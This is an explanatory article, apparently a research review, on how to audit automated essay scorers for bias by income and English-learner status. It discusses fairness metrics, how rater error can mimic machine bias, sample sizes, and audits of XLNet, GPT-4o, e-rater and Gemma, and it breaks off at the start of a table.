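The SMD also depends on which standard deviation is used. Dividing by the standard deviation of all twelve human scores gives English learners an SMD of −0.17, while dividing by the standard deviation of their own human scores, which is only 0.71, gives −0.35 for the same errors. A report should therefore state which standard deviation it uses. Using a common one makes comparisons between groups easier.

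To find the conditional score difference, the auditor compares the machine scores of students with the same human score. Among students with a human score of 1, the English learner got a 2 from the machine and the other student got a 1, a difference of +1. Among those with a 2, the two English learners averaged 1.5 and the other student got a 2, a difference of −0.5. Among those with a 3, the English learner got a 2 and the two other students averaged 3.5, a difference of −1.5. Averaged over the four English learners, the difference is −0.38, which is larger than the overall difference. The English learner with the highest human score lost the most, as would happen if the machine pulled the group's scores toward the group's own average.

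*The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) uses regression to calculate overall accuracy, overall difference and conditional difference, and reports each as the share of variation in the errors that group membership explains. This summarises many groups in one figure, but it doesn't show which groups are disadvantaged and it makes harm to small groups look minor. If English learners write a tenth of the essays and the machine scores them 0.3 of a standard deviation too low, three times the accepted limit, group membership explains only about 2% of the variation in errors when the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6. Auditors should always report the differences in points as well.

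Yang and colleagues subtract the mean absolute error for poorer students from that for better-off students, and describe a positive result as bias "towards" the better-off. A positive result means that the machine makes larger errors on better-off students' essays, not that it favors them. A group can have large errors without losing points on average, if the machine overrates some of the group's essays as much as it underrates others.

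Other audits count right and wrong decisions at each score. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (Plasencia-Calaña, 2025) uses a test called equalized odds. For a score of 4, it compares across groups how often essays with a human score of 4 also get a 4 from the machine, and how often essays with a different human score wrongly get a 4. This suits exams with a pass mark, where a small average error may conceal many wrong decisions at the boundary. It becomes unreliable for rare scores. If a group has three essays with a human score of 6, the machine's success rate on them can only be 0, a third, two-thirds or 1.

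Developers can do most of this with RSMTool, a free program from Madnani and colleagues. It builds or checks a scoring model and produces a report comparing the model's performance across groups the user defines. Loukina and colleagues added their three measures to it, and Yang and colleagues used it for their audit.

### Why a scorer cannot satisfy every definition

An imperfect scorer must usually fail at least one of these measures if the groups differ in average quality. Suppose raters are always right, two equally large groups average 3.5 and 2.5, and the machine moves every score a fifth of the way toward the overall average of 3. Essays of equal quality still get equal scores, so there is no conditional difference. But the groups' machine averages become 3.4 and 2.6, so the stronger group loses 0.1 of a point and the weaker one gains 0.1.

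A developer could correct the averages by adding 0.1 to the score of every essay from the stronger group and subtracting 0.1 from the score of every essay from the weaker one. The overall difference would then be zero, but two equally good essays from different groups would get scores 0.2 apart.

Loukina and colleagues showed the same conflict with 26,710 spoken answers to an English test, from an equal number of speakers of Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. They worked with speech, but the arithmetic is the same for essays. They simulated several scorers, one of which added random noise to the human score without using first language. Its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, but German speakers had an SMD of −0.13 and Japanese speakers 0.11, both outside the limit. German speakers had the highest average human score, 3.35 on a four-point scale, and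 Japanese speakers the lowest, 2.29, so the scorer's errors at the ends of the scale fell mainly on these two groups. When the researchers selected 450 answers per language with the same mix of human scores in each group, every SMD for this scorer fell below 0.02.

Another invented scorer ignored the answers and used only the speaker's native country and the country where the speaker took the test. It did better on overall score difference than a scorer that had a 0.97 correlation with the raters, because it gave each country roughly its usual average. It failed badly on conditional score difference, which an audit of overall differences alone would have missed.

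They then tested three versions of a real scoring engine:

| Version of the engine | Correlation with human scores | Variation in errors due to first language: overall difference | The same: conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, all 77 features | 0.71 | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| A separate model for each first language | 0.72 | Not significant | 13.5% |
| One model, the 34 features that varied least by language | 0.67 | 4.5% | 3.0% |

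Using a separate model for each group centered the group's scores on its own average. This removed the overall difference between groups but more than doubled the conditional difference, which compares speakers with the same human score. Dropping features that differed between equally scored speakers halved the conditional difference, but it increased the overall difference and reduced accuracy somewhat. For German speakers, the first engine's error had opposite signs on the two measures. Compared with Spanish speakers, they scored 0.11 lower overall relative to the raters, but 0.16 higher among speakers with the same human score.

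All the definitions can hold at the same time only if the machine reproduces the human scores exactly or the groups have the same distribution of scores. Loukina and colleagues say that no definition is more important in principle. A country that uses a scorer only at home, and never compares its scores with those of other countries, might care most about equal accuracy. In an international test that decides university places, people compete on one scale, and the researchers consider a large conditional difference unacceptable. The same reasoning applies to a state school test with one passing score for everyone. The overall difference still matters to a school that replaces human raters with a machine, because it shows how much each group's published results will change for reasons unrelated to its writing.

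Under another definition, a machine score of 3 should represent the same level of writing whoever received it. To test this, the auditor groups essays by machine score and compares the average human scores of different student groups at each machine score. An imperfect scorer that treats equal essays equally will often fail this test. Among essays it scores 3, those from the weaker group will include more overrated 2s and fewer underrated 4s, because that group wrote more 2s and fewer 4s.

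### Raters' errors can look like machine bias

The definition of scoring bias requires comparing essays of equal quality, but a human score is only an estimate of quality, so essays matched by human score may not be equal in quality. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities, define an essay's true score as the average it would get from a very large number of trained raters. One rater's score differs from the true score by some error, and Kelley's formula from the previous section applies to that error too.

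Say that human scores have a reliability of 0.8 within each group, and that the groups average 3.5 and 2.5. The expected true scores of essays that raters gave a 3 are:

- in the higher-scoring group, 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 3.1;
- in the lower-scoring group, 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 2.9.

A scorer that gave every essay its true score would therefore show a conditional score difference of 0.2 against the lower-scoring group. If the standard deviation is about 1, that is twice the accepted limit for an SMD. A developer who adjusted the scorer to remove this difference would give essays from the lower-scoring group 0.2 points more than equally good essays from the other group. Equalized odds has the same weakness because it also sorts essays by human score.

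For simplicity, Loukina and colleagues treated human scores as the gold standard. Their simulations don't reveal this problem because the best simulated scorers started from the human scores and so copied the raters' errors. The two raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.66. With that reliability and average scores of 3.35 for German speakers and 2.29 for Japanese speakers, a scorer that gave every speaker their true score would rate German speakers about 0.36 of a point above Japanese speakers with the same human score. The difference for the actual engine was 0.49, so rater error could account for much of it.

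Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022), in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, developed a test that allows for raters' errors. It matches essays on a combination of the human and machine scores, chosen to hold all the information the two scores give about the true score. ETS researchers have also used errors-in-variables regression, a method that corrects for noise in one of its inputs. With two groups, the corrected difference comes down to:

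corrected difference = machine gap − (slope ÷ reliability) × human gap

The slope is the number of points by which machine scores rise, within a group, for each extra point in the human score. For the perfect scorer, both gaps are 1 and the slope is 0.8, because part of any rise in human scores is error. Without the correction, the difference is 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. With it, the difference is 1 − (0.8 ÷ 0.8) × 1 = 0. If a scorer took an extra 0.1 of a point from everyone in the lower-scoring group, the machine gap would be 1.1 and the corrected difference would be 0.1, which equals the bias.

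The correction depends on an accurate estimate of reliability, so the sample needs essays with two independent scores. If 100 essays per group had two scores with a correlation of 0.8, the true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.87. Putting those values into the formula for the perfect scorer gives corrected differences from −0.10 to 0.08, almost as wide as the range an auditor is trying to enforce. Texas's refitting sample in 2024 consisted mostly of essays on which raters agreed. Using only such essays would overstate reliability and leave part of the false difference in place.

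Raters' errors also distort comparisons of accuracy between groups. Half the average squared difference between two raters' scores estimates how much error one rater contributes, and Casabianca and colleagues subtract that from the machine's average squared error. Suppose the machine's squared error is 0.50 for English learners and 0.40 for other students, and rater error accounts for 0.30 and 0.20 of those totals. The machine's own error is then 0.20 for both groups, and its scores for English learners look less accurate only because raters disagree more about those essays.

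None of this helps if the raters share a bias, because their agreement makes the bias look like reliable evidence of quality. Fresh scores from more careful raters can expose a shared bias, and so can students' results on the rest of the test. Test publishers have long checked individual questions for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when students of equal ability in different groups have different chances of doing well on a question.

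An auditor can treat the essay as one such question and match students by their results on the rest of the test. If, among students who got 20 of 30 multiple-choice answers right, the machine gives a 4 or better to 30 of 100 English learners and 40 of 100 other students, the odds are 30 to 70 for English learners and 40 to 60 for the others, a ratio of 0.64. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines these ratios across all multiple-choice scores, and a combined ratio near 1 means little DIF. The auditor then repeats the calculation with the human scores. If the combined ratio is near 1 for the human scores but well below 1 for the machine scores, the machine has added the disadvantage.

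If the human scores also give 0.64, the raters may be biased, or English learners may write less well than they read. A reading test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Multiple-choice results also contain errors, so the earlier problem recurs in a milder form unless the auditor corrects for them or the rest of the test is long.

If a difference survives these checks, the same idea can help trace it to particular features in a feature-based scorer. Differential feature functioning compares the average value of one feature, such as grammar, across groups of writers with the same score. In the demonstration report by Madnani and colleagues, the grammar values for one of the made-up language groups are lower at every score. In real data, that pattern would justify a closer look at the feature but wouldn't prove it biased, since the group might really have weaker grammar and make up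 for it elsewhere.

### How many essays an audit needs

Small samples can make a biased scorer look fair. To detect a difference of a given size between two groups' average errors, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, the auditor needs this many essays in each group:

essays per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of errors ÷ difference)²

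The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, when the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, takes 2 × 7.85 × 36, or about 565, essays per group. The errors have that standard deviation when machine and human scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.82. At a correlation of 0.70 the errors vary more, and about 940 essays per group are needed. If the correlation is 0.82 but the difference is only 0.05, the number quadruples from 565 to about 2,260.

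However many essays by other students an auditor has, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 283 essays by English learners. An audit of a single essay task may not have that many. Yang and colleagues had 20,626 essays on 12 tasks, or about 1,700 per task. If a tenth were by English learners, each task would have around 170 of their essays, and a true difference of 0.10 would reach statistical significance only a little more than half the time. Averaging the twelve within-task differences uses the full sample and avoids the distortion that pooling the essays would introduce.

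A result that isn't significant therefore doesn't show that a scorer is fair. A confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, is more informative. With 565 essays per group, the 95% interval extends about 0.07 on either side of the estimate. If the observed difference is 0.05, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.12, which includes values beyond the 0.10 limit. To show that the difference is within the limit, an auditor needs the whole interval to fall between −0.10 and 0.10. Even if the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of getting such an interval requires about 760 essays per group.

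Testing many combinations causes the opposite problem. Yang and colleagues looked at five student characteristics on 12 tasks with three regression measures, which makes 180 tests for each scoring method. At the 5% level, about nine would be significant even if there were no real differences. A result deserves more trust if the same group is disadvantaged on most tasks, or if it recurs in a new sample, than if it appears on only one task. The auditor should also count students and not just essays, since several essays by one student provide less independent evidence than the same number by different students.

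### Why predicting scores from demographics doesn't measure bias

Plasencia-Calaña tried a quicker test for bias that involves no scoring system. For each of the 15 tasks in PERSUADE 2.0, a model predicted the human scores from students' demographic information alone. Agreement with the human scores (QWK) ranged from 0.003, on a task about phones and driving, to 0.81, on one about seeking multiple opinions. Plasencia-Calaña describes the 0.81 as very high bias that an automated scorer could perpetuate.

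Demographics will predict scores whenever groups differ in average score, whatever the cause. Suppose raters make no mistakes and two equally large groups average 3.5 and 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. A model that predicts each student's group average has an average squared error of 1. The average squared difference expected by chance is 1.5, so the model's QWK is 1 − 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.33, even though every essay was scored fairly. A QWK like this reflects a score gap, which may come from unequal schooling, biased raters or both.

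A weak relationship between demographics and human scores doesn't show that a machine is unbiased either. Human scores on the phones and driving task were almost unrelated to demographics, but a machine could still have scored every English learner's essay lower than the human raters did. Detecting that requires a comparison that includes the machine's scores.

The 0.81 is also odd because none of the seven automated scorers that Plasencia-Calaña tested on the same task did better than 0.65, although all of them had the essay text as input. Demographics can hardly contain more information about the quality of an essay than the essay does. Perhaps some combination of labels happened to pick out a batch of essays with similar scores, or the task's test sample was small or unusual. Either would be a reason to examine the data before drawing conclusions about raters.

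Predicting scores from demographics can still help an auditor choose which tasks to examine. On tasks where the prediction works well, the groups' human scores are far apart. The fairness definitions conflict most on these tasks, and rater error creates the largest false differences.

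## What audits show about economic disadvantage

In PERSUADE 2.0, the human scores of better-off and economically disadvantaged students differ by 0.67 of a point on average. With a gap that wide, rater error can create a misleading difference in an audit by income. The clearest estimate comes from a fine-tuned scorer, which scored disadvantaged students about a tenth of a standard deviation lower than other students with the same human score. Ordinary rater error could produce most of that difference.

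### One scorer behind a headline

*A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage* (Litman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared a feature-based scorer, a neural network and a hybrid of the two. The scorers judged only how well upper elementary students used evidence from a nonfiction text when evaluating its author's claims. The audit covered 735 essays from one urban school district in Maryland, 55% of them written by students from low-income families. Two raters had scored each essay.

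The feature-based scorer, the neural network and the hybrid had different biases, involving gender, race and economic status. Wang, Matsumura and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions to Research on Automated Writing Scoring and Feedback Systems*, judge the hybrid the fairest because it appeared biased only in how accurately it scored boys and girls. Any bias by economic status must therefore have come from the other two. Gender bias was the biggest problem overall. Boys wrote shorter essays, and when the researchers removed word count from the features, the scores became fairer by gender but less accurate.

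The audit was too small to rule out income bias in the hybrid. If the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, as in the previous section's sample-size example, an audit of about 400 low-income students and 330 others would detect a true difference of 0.10 only about 60% of the time. The neural designs also predate BERT.

Yang and colleagues had far more data, with 20,626 essays on 12 tasks from PERSUADE 2.0. They tested nine existing scoring methods, published between 2014 and 2020. Five were trained on essays from the same task they would score. The other four were trained on essays from other tasks, as a school's scorer must be when the school sets a new question and has no scored answers to it. Same-task scorers were more accurate. The best, a shortened BERT, reached an average QWK of 0.811, against 0.744 for the best cross-task scorer, which was feature-based.

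Yang and colleagues also concluded that same-task scorers are more biased by economic status, which would mean that a school has to accept less fairness to get more accuracy. However, this conclusion depends heavily on one scorer, SKIPFLOW-LSTM, a 2018 neural network designed to measure how well an essay's sentences fit together. This is the network from the first section that had problems on 10 of 12 tasks. The table gives the average number of tasks, out of 12, on which each measure found a statistically significant difference by economic status.

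| Measure | Five same-task scorers | Same-task scorers without SKIPFLOW-LSTM | Four cross-task scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score accuracy | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Overall score difference | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Conditional score difference | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Without SKIPFLOW-LSTM, the same-task scorers do better than the cross-task ones on both overall measures, and only the conditional score difference still supports the headline finding. The gap in average error size between income groups averages 0.07 of a point for the same-task scorers and 0.02 for the cross-task ones, but excluding SKIPFLOW-LSTM lowers the same-task average to 0.01.

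SKIPFLOW-LSTM's results are also odd. On the first three tasks, economic status explained almost the same share of the variation in its squared errors (11.1%, 7.8% and 5.1%) as in its signed errors (11.2%, 7.9% and 5.2%), whereas the two shares differ for the other scorers. The shares would match if every error were either zero or the same fixed amount in the same direction, which is unlikely for a scorer that predicts decimals. The researchers may have made a mistake in running this scorer. They published their code, so someone could check.

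The direction of the bias is also unclear, because a difference in error size doesn't show which group gains. Yang and colleagues also define a positive difference as bias toward better-off students, but treat it as favoring poorer students when they discuss their results. Using the second interpretation, they conclude that cross-task scorers tend to favor poorer students and same-task scorers better-off ones. Apart from SKIPFLOW-LSTM's, these differences are tiny, at most 0.06 of a point.

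### Students with the same human score

The conditional score difference deserves more attention because it compares students who received the same score from human raters. On the tasks where this difference was significant for the other same-task scorers, economic status explained 1.2% to 2.6% of the variation in their errors. The two income groups are similar in size, and these scorers typically miss the human score by a little under half a point. If their errors follow a bell curve, students from the two groups with the same human score received machine scores that differed by about 0.1 to 0.2 of a point on average on those tasks.

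At least eight of these ten significant results came from the same three tasks, and three different scorers contributed to them. When several designs differ from the raters in the same way on the same tasks, the human scores may be the cause. Rater error makes even a perfectly accurate scorer seem to mark down the lower-scoring group. This false difference is clearest in accurate scorers because they have less random error to obscure it. The same-task scorers may therefore look more biased partly because they are more accurate.

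Yang and colleagues' measure has no sign, so it can't show which group lost points. *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024) reports the direction of the difference. Kwako and Ormerod work for Cambium Assessment, the vendor of Texas's scoring engine. They fine-tuned XLNet, a 2019 language model that can read much longer texts than BERT, on 12,422 essays from PERSUADE 2.0 and tested it on 10,356 others. The model's QWK with the final human scores was 0.864, compared with 0.745 between the collection's human raters.

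The researchers weighted the essays so that both groups had the same mix of human scores. The gaps below are in standard deviations, and a negative gap means XLNet scored the group lower than the comparison group. Figures are available for both groups on 11 tasks.

| Group | Overall gap | Standard error | Range of gaps by task | Average of the task gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economically disadvantaged students | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.04 to −0.27 | −0.13 |
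| English learners | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.09 to −0.37 | −0.21 |

After Kwako and Ormerod corrected for the number of comparisons, neither overall gap nor any single-task gap was statistically significant. Two smaller gaps were significant, one of 0.06 in favor of girls and one of 0.07 against Black students compared with White students. The result for economic disadvantage is surprising because that gap is about five times its standard error. Kwako and Ormerod don't report its p-value, so it is unclear why the gap wasn't significant.

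On all 11 tasks, XLNet gave disadvantaged students lower scores than other students with the same human score. The same was true of English learners. If a scorer were equally likely to err in either direction on each task, all 11 gaps would go in the same direction about once in a thousand audits. The overall figures may understate the gaps, since they are smaller than the average of the task gaps. Pooling students who answered different questions can make the overall gap smaller.

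But rater error would also push every gap in the same direction, and a rough calculation suggests how far. Two raters scored each essay in PERSUADE 2.0, with a third resolving disagreements where necessary. If the agreement of 0.745 between raters stands for the reliability of one rater, the reliability of two raters' combined score is:

2 × 0.745 ÷ (1 + 0.745) = 0.85

At the same human score, a perfectly accurate scorer would then place disadvantaged students below the others by:

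(1 − 0.85) × 0.67 = 0.10 of a point

The standard deviation of the scores is roughly one point, so this is also about 0.10 of a standard deviation. That is as large as XLNet's overall gap and accounts for most of its average task gap. The gap in human scores for English learners is almost the same size, at 0.66 points, so rater error would again produce a gap of about 0.10, only about half of their average task gap of −0.21. The calculation is approximate, and rater error explains less if the gap in human scores within each task is smaller than the pooled 0.67.

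It also does not reveal a bias that all the raters share. Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge that XLNet could be fairer than the raters even though it widens the gaps in the raters' scores. Testing this would require outside evidence of students' ability, such as their results on other questions, and the researchers know of no public dataset that includes it.

### Recognizing a group and marking it down

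Kwako and Ormerod also tested whether XLNet's hidden state, the list of numbers that its final layer converts into a score, contained information about students' backgrounds. They replaced the final layer with one trained to predict the student's group and kept the rest of the fine-tuned model frozen.

Economic disadvantage was hard to predict from the hidden state. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance, ranged from 0.07 to 0.28 across the 11 tasks. Separate XLNet models trained only to predict economic status from the text reached kappas of up to 0.46. English learner status was also generally hard to predict from the hidden state, except in essays about distance learning, where kappa was 0.75.

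Even an accurate prediction would not show that the scorer uses the information. For example, a hidden state could consist of two numbers, one tracking how well the student organized the essay and the other how much regional vocabulary it contains. If the scoring layer gave the first number a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, and the replacement layer did the opposite, the replacement layer would predict the student's region well. Changing the vocabulary would still not affect the score.

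Some ability to predict the group is also unavoidable if groups differ in average score. Suppose two equally large groups average 0.67 points apart, with a standard deviation of one point in each. Someone who guessed "disadvantaged" for every essay that scored below the midpoint between the averages would be right 63% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.26, close to the top of the range that Kwako and Ormerod found. They did not adjust for students' scores, so a hidden state that encoded only writing quality could have produced much the same result. The classifier that Wang and colleagues used on California science answers was more informative here, because it had to distinguish between answers with the same score.

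The pattern across tasks also gives little reason to think XLNet marked students down because it recognized their backgrounds. The largest gap for disadvantaged students, −0.27, was in essays about driverless cars, where the replacement layer was worst at predicting economic status. For English learners, the two largest gaps were on tasks where the layer could not identify them at all, although those tasks may have had few English learners. A more direct test would be to remove the group information from the hidden state and see whether the scores change. Kwako and Ormerod suggest that removing it might reduce bias, but warn that this could make the scorer less accurate.

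### GPT-4o without a matched comparison

Researchers have done less to check prompted scorers for bias by income. The Learning Agency, an American education organization that helped create ASAP 2.0, tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025). The model scored about 5,200 essays that were left out of the public release of ASAP 2.0, so it was unlikely to have seen them in training. The prompt included the rubric, a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that receive each score.

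GPT-4o's average scores for economically disadvantaged students and for others differed by 0.375 standard deviations. The gap between English learners and others was 0.337 standard deviations. Burleigh and colleagues considered gaps below 0.5 unimportant in practice and concluded that there was no meaningful difference by income or English learner status.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because both figures are gaps in the machine's own scores. A scorer that assigned scores at random would have a gap of zero and pass easily. As a next step, Burleigh and colleagues suggest comparing students whose work is equally good.

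Burleigh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's average with the raters' average for each group. The two differed significantly for nearly every group, including both income groups, but the researchers describe all the effects as small or negligible. Their cutoff of 0.5 is five times the 0.10 threshold that ETS researchers proposed for investigating a group's standardized mean difference. A difference they regard as small could therefore still be large enough for a testing company to investigate.

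GPT-4o also avoided extreme scores, giving mostly 3s and 4s and never a 6. The instruction may have encouraged this by stating that only 0.61% of essays receive a 6. Burleigh and colleagues point out that the system could be unfair even when group averages look alike, if strong writers from historically low-scoring groups miss the high scores a teacher would give them. Their comparisons of averages can't show how many disadvantaged students this affected.

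GPT-4o is the newest model in these audits of real essays by income, and it is several generations old. Testing newer models is difficult partly because many researchers still use the original ASAP essays, which have no demographic labels. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026), a study of small models that can run on a home computer, used those essays and describes fairness across groups as "untestable on this benchmark". Researchers could use PERSUADE 2.0 or ASAP 2.0 to repeat these audits on a current model without collecting new essays.

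### Backgrounds that researchers made up

Some researchers supply the student's background themselves, so they don't need income records. These experiments test whether a model reacts to a stated or implied background, but they can't show how it scores the writing of students who are actually poor.

In Warr's experiment with invented student descriptions, ChatGPT gave lower scores to students described as poorer. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* reports that the scores also depended on the order of requests within a conversation. The model apparently compared students with one another as it went, so part of the gap may come from the order in which Warr presented them.

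*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, presented at a comparative education conference in March 2026, reports a different result. The study used writing by 652 adolescents aged 13 to 16 from a trial of a mental health program, and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024, score it out of 100. It compared four versions of the instruction:

| What the instruction included besides the writing | Change in score compared with the writing alone |
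|---|---|
| Demographic information | +2.22 |
| A rubric | −3.04 |
| Both | +0.50, not statistically significant |

The trial did not record the students' socioeconomic status, so the researchers simulated it using access to services such as healthcare and specialty stores. Scores rose across socioeconomic groups when the instruction included demographic information. *Fairness vs. Overcorrection*, a poster from an April 2026 conference, appears to describe the same experiment, so the poster shouldn't count as separate evidence.

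The researchers interpret the increase as possible overcorrection, in which newer models inflate marginalized students' scores to seem fair. The results by race and income give this little support. White students' scores rose by 1.73 points, while those of Black and Asian students didn't change significantly. An increase across all income groups looks more like general leniency than favoritism toward poorer students. The writing samples were personal reflections, not school essays, and 88% of the participants were assigned female at birth.

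*Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, also presented in April 2026, used mathematics problems instead of essays. Its two worksheets had the same mathematics and the same errors, and each deserved a score of 67%. One mentioned Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals, and the other mentioned Dollar General, a pickup truck and quinceañeras. Eight models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, graded each worksheet 30 times.

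GPT-4 Turbo scored the poorer version 2.13 points lower, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored it 10.17 points lower. GPT-4o mini scored it one point higher, but that difference was not significant. The other five models gave both versions the same score. Several models gave perfect marks despite the mistakes, so identical scores are not evidence of fairness. The paper's table lists the overall difference as +1.41, which would favor the poorer version, but the eight models' results average −1.41.

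Grading the same worksheet thirty times measures how consistently a model grades it, but not whether the penalty would appear with other problems or other signs of wealth. The violin recitals and quinceañeras differ in ethnic associations as well as cost, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of social class. It does show that details irrelevant to the answer can change the grade that some models give.

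### What one income label can conceal

The best-measured gap from real essays is XLNet's, at 0.10 standard deviations. This is about a tenth of a point, equivalent to one disadvantaged student in ten scoring one point lower than a comparable student. It is about a seventh of the 0.67-point gap in human scores, and rater error could account for all of the XLNet gap. If the penalty is real, it would still matter on an exam that decides who graduates, because small differences affect many students near the passing score.

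The evidence for a consistent direction of bias is narrower than the number of studies suggests. Yang and colleagues and Kwako and Ormerod used the same essay collection, so any quirk in its human scores would affect both audits. Burleigh and colleagues used a different collection, but it shares at least one essay task, about exploring Venus, with the first. Their analysis also doesn't show whether GPT-4o differed from the raters more for one income group than for the other. The Maryland essays come from a separate collection, but there are few of them.

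English learner status can explain only part of XLNet's gap for disadvantaged students. In PERSUADE 2.0, English learners wrote 8.6% of the essays and disadvantaged students wrote 37.1%, so English learners wrote at most 23% of the disadvantaged group's essays. With an average gap of −0.21, English learners would account for at most about −0.05 of the disadvantaged group's average gap of −0.13 across tasks, which is less than half.

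The yes-or-no income label does not show how the rest of the gap is distributed. One scorer might give every disadvantaged student 0.1 of a point too little. Another might score two-thirds of them correctly and give the remaining third, perhaps those in the deepest poverty, 0.3 of a point too little. The average error would be the same for both scorers, so an audit that used only the label could not distinguish them.

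## What audits show about English learners and first language

XLNet's scores had a larger average gap for English learners than for economically disadvantaged students, and rater error accounts for only about half of the English learners' gap. Audits in schools compare English learners with everyone else, including native speakers and students no longer classified as English learners. Audits of tests such as the TOEFL, where nearly everyone is writing in a second language, compare speakers of different first languages.

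A scorer can pass one comparison and fail the other. If it scored all non-native writers half a point too low, a comparison of first languages would show no difference between German and Korean speakers. If it underrated only Korean speakers, a school district where most English learners speak Spanish might never notice the bias by comparing English learners with other students.

### English learners in schools

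Wilson and Huang (2024), in *Validity of automated essay scores for elementary-age English language learners*, studied MI Write, a program that scores student writing in classrooms, using a sample of 2,829 students in grades 3 to 5. They tested how well MI Write's scores and human scores predicted students' results on two other writing tests, one designed for English learners and one that the state gives to all students. For English learners, MI Write predicted both results about as well as human scores. But both kinds of score were less closely related to state test results for English learners than for other students. Wilson and Huang conclude that MI Write reproduces the biases of human scoring without adding its own.

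The weaker relationship doesn't have to come from biased scoring. Schools remove the English learner label from the most proficient students, so the remaining group probably varies less in writing ability, and the same amount of rating error then hides more of the real differences. Suppose each real point of essay quality is worth 10 points on the state test, and rating errors have a variance of 0.25 for everyone. If quality has a variance of 1 among other students and 0.5 among English learners, the slopes are:

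- for other students, 10 × 1 ÷ 1.25 = 8 state test points per essay point;
- for English learners, 10 × 0.5 ÷ 0.75 = 6.7.

Essay scores would predict English learners' results less well even if every rater were fair.

A uniform penalty also would not show up in the slopes. If MI Write scored every English learner half a point too low, it would still rank them in the same order and predict their state test results equally well within the group. Only a comparison between groups would reveal the penalty, because English learners would do better on the state test than other students with the same MI Write score.

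The outside test can have its own problems, as Matta, Mercer and Keller-Margulis (2023) suggest in *Implications of Bias in Automated Writing Quality Scores*. They used writeAlizer, a free open-source program, to score essays from a state writing exam by 421 students in grades 4 and 7. They found no evidence that its scores predicted exam results differently for students of different racial or ethnic groups. But among the fourth graders, groups with the same writeAlizer scores differed in their overall state test results three years later, though not in their scores on the essay. The researchers suspect the difference came from the multiple-choice questions on revising and editing, which may measure something other than writing. An auditor who relied on the overall test result could have blamed the essay scorer for a difference that may have come from the multiple-choice section. The study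 didn't compare English learners with other students, and its sample was too small to rule out a small bias.

Schools may also use automated scores to identify students who need help. *Assessing the accuracy of automated writing evaluation* (Zhang and Wilson, 2025) tested how well MI Write predicted proficiency in English language arts in the middle grades. Overall accuracy was acceptable, but it was less consistent for English learners than for other students. Even if the errors cancel out on average, some students miss help they need and others get it unnecessarily.

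### e-rater and memorized essays

First-language differences in automated scoring came to attention through e-rater, whose scores ETS researchers compared with human scores on the GRE and the TOEFL in a 2012 article. *An Annotated Bibliography of Writing Assessment* (Haswell, Donnelly and colleagues, 2012) quotes their conclusion that the differences between groups were generally not large but "substantial enough that they should not be ignored". The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, reports that e-rater tended to overrate TOEFL essays from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. *A few more e-rater notes*, a post on the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources, reports an effect of 0.25 standard deviations for China and a smaller one for Korea, and says that Arabic and Hindi speakers got lower scores from e-rater than from human raters.

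The ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might explain the Chinese result. These schools have students memorize long passages to reproduce in the exam whatever the question. For example, a student might learn a sentence claiming that something improves people's health, then insert "the internet" or "living in the country" as needed. A human rater may notice that the passage barely addresses the question and lower the score. e-rater can detect essays that are completely off topic, but it may miss text that is only slightly off topic, and it gives credit for the passage's good grammar and clear structure.

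Results from the GRE fit this explanation better than one based on language alone. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, found that e-rater scored essays from mainland China much higher than human raters did, but not essays from other Asian countries or from Taiwan, where people speak the same language. Coaching could differ between Taiwan and the mainland, but the researchers didn't test this directly, and Taiwanese essays did get inflated scores on the TOEFL. Memorized text can't be the only cause, because Haswell and colleagues report that, for certain groups, e-rater also gave higher scores than human raters to well-organized essays with flawed grammar.

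The effect on a student's result depended on how ETS used the machine score. On the GRE, a disagreement between e-rater and the first human rater only triggered a second human rating. On the TOEFL, ETS averaged the two scores. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) recommended this for the test's independent writing task as long as the scores were within 1.5 points. A student who got a 3 from the rater and a 4.4 from e-rater would receive 3.7 without further checks. Averaging would reduce the mean advantage for writers from China from 0.25 to about 0.13 standard deviations. If coaching was the cause, this advantage went to students who could afford lessons.

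### Gemma's scores within each band

Gayed tested a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 on essays from all eleven first-language groups in TOEFL11. The model had not been trained on any of the collection's essay tasks. It scored each essay on the TOEFL's five-point scale in half-point steps, but the public collection gives human scores only as low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). Gayed therefore compared the model's scores for essays in the same human band.

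For each band, Gayed measured how many standard deviations each essay's machine score was above or below the band's average, then averaged these offsets by first language. A positive offset in the table means Gemma scored a group higher than other essays in the same bands. The offsets average zero by design, so they would not reveal a penalty that applied to every group.

| First language | Share of essays raters put in the high band | Share of those that Gemma also put there | Offset | Essays in Gemma's training set |
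|---|---|---|---|---|
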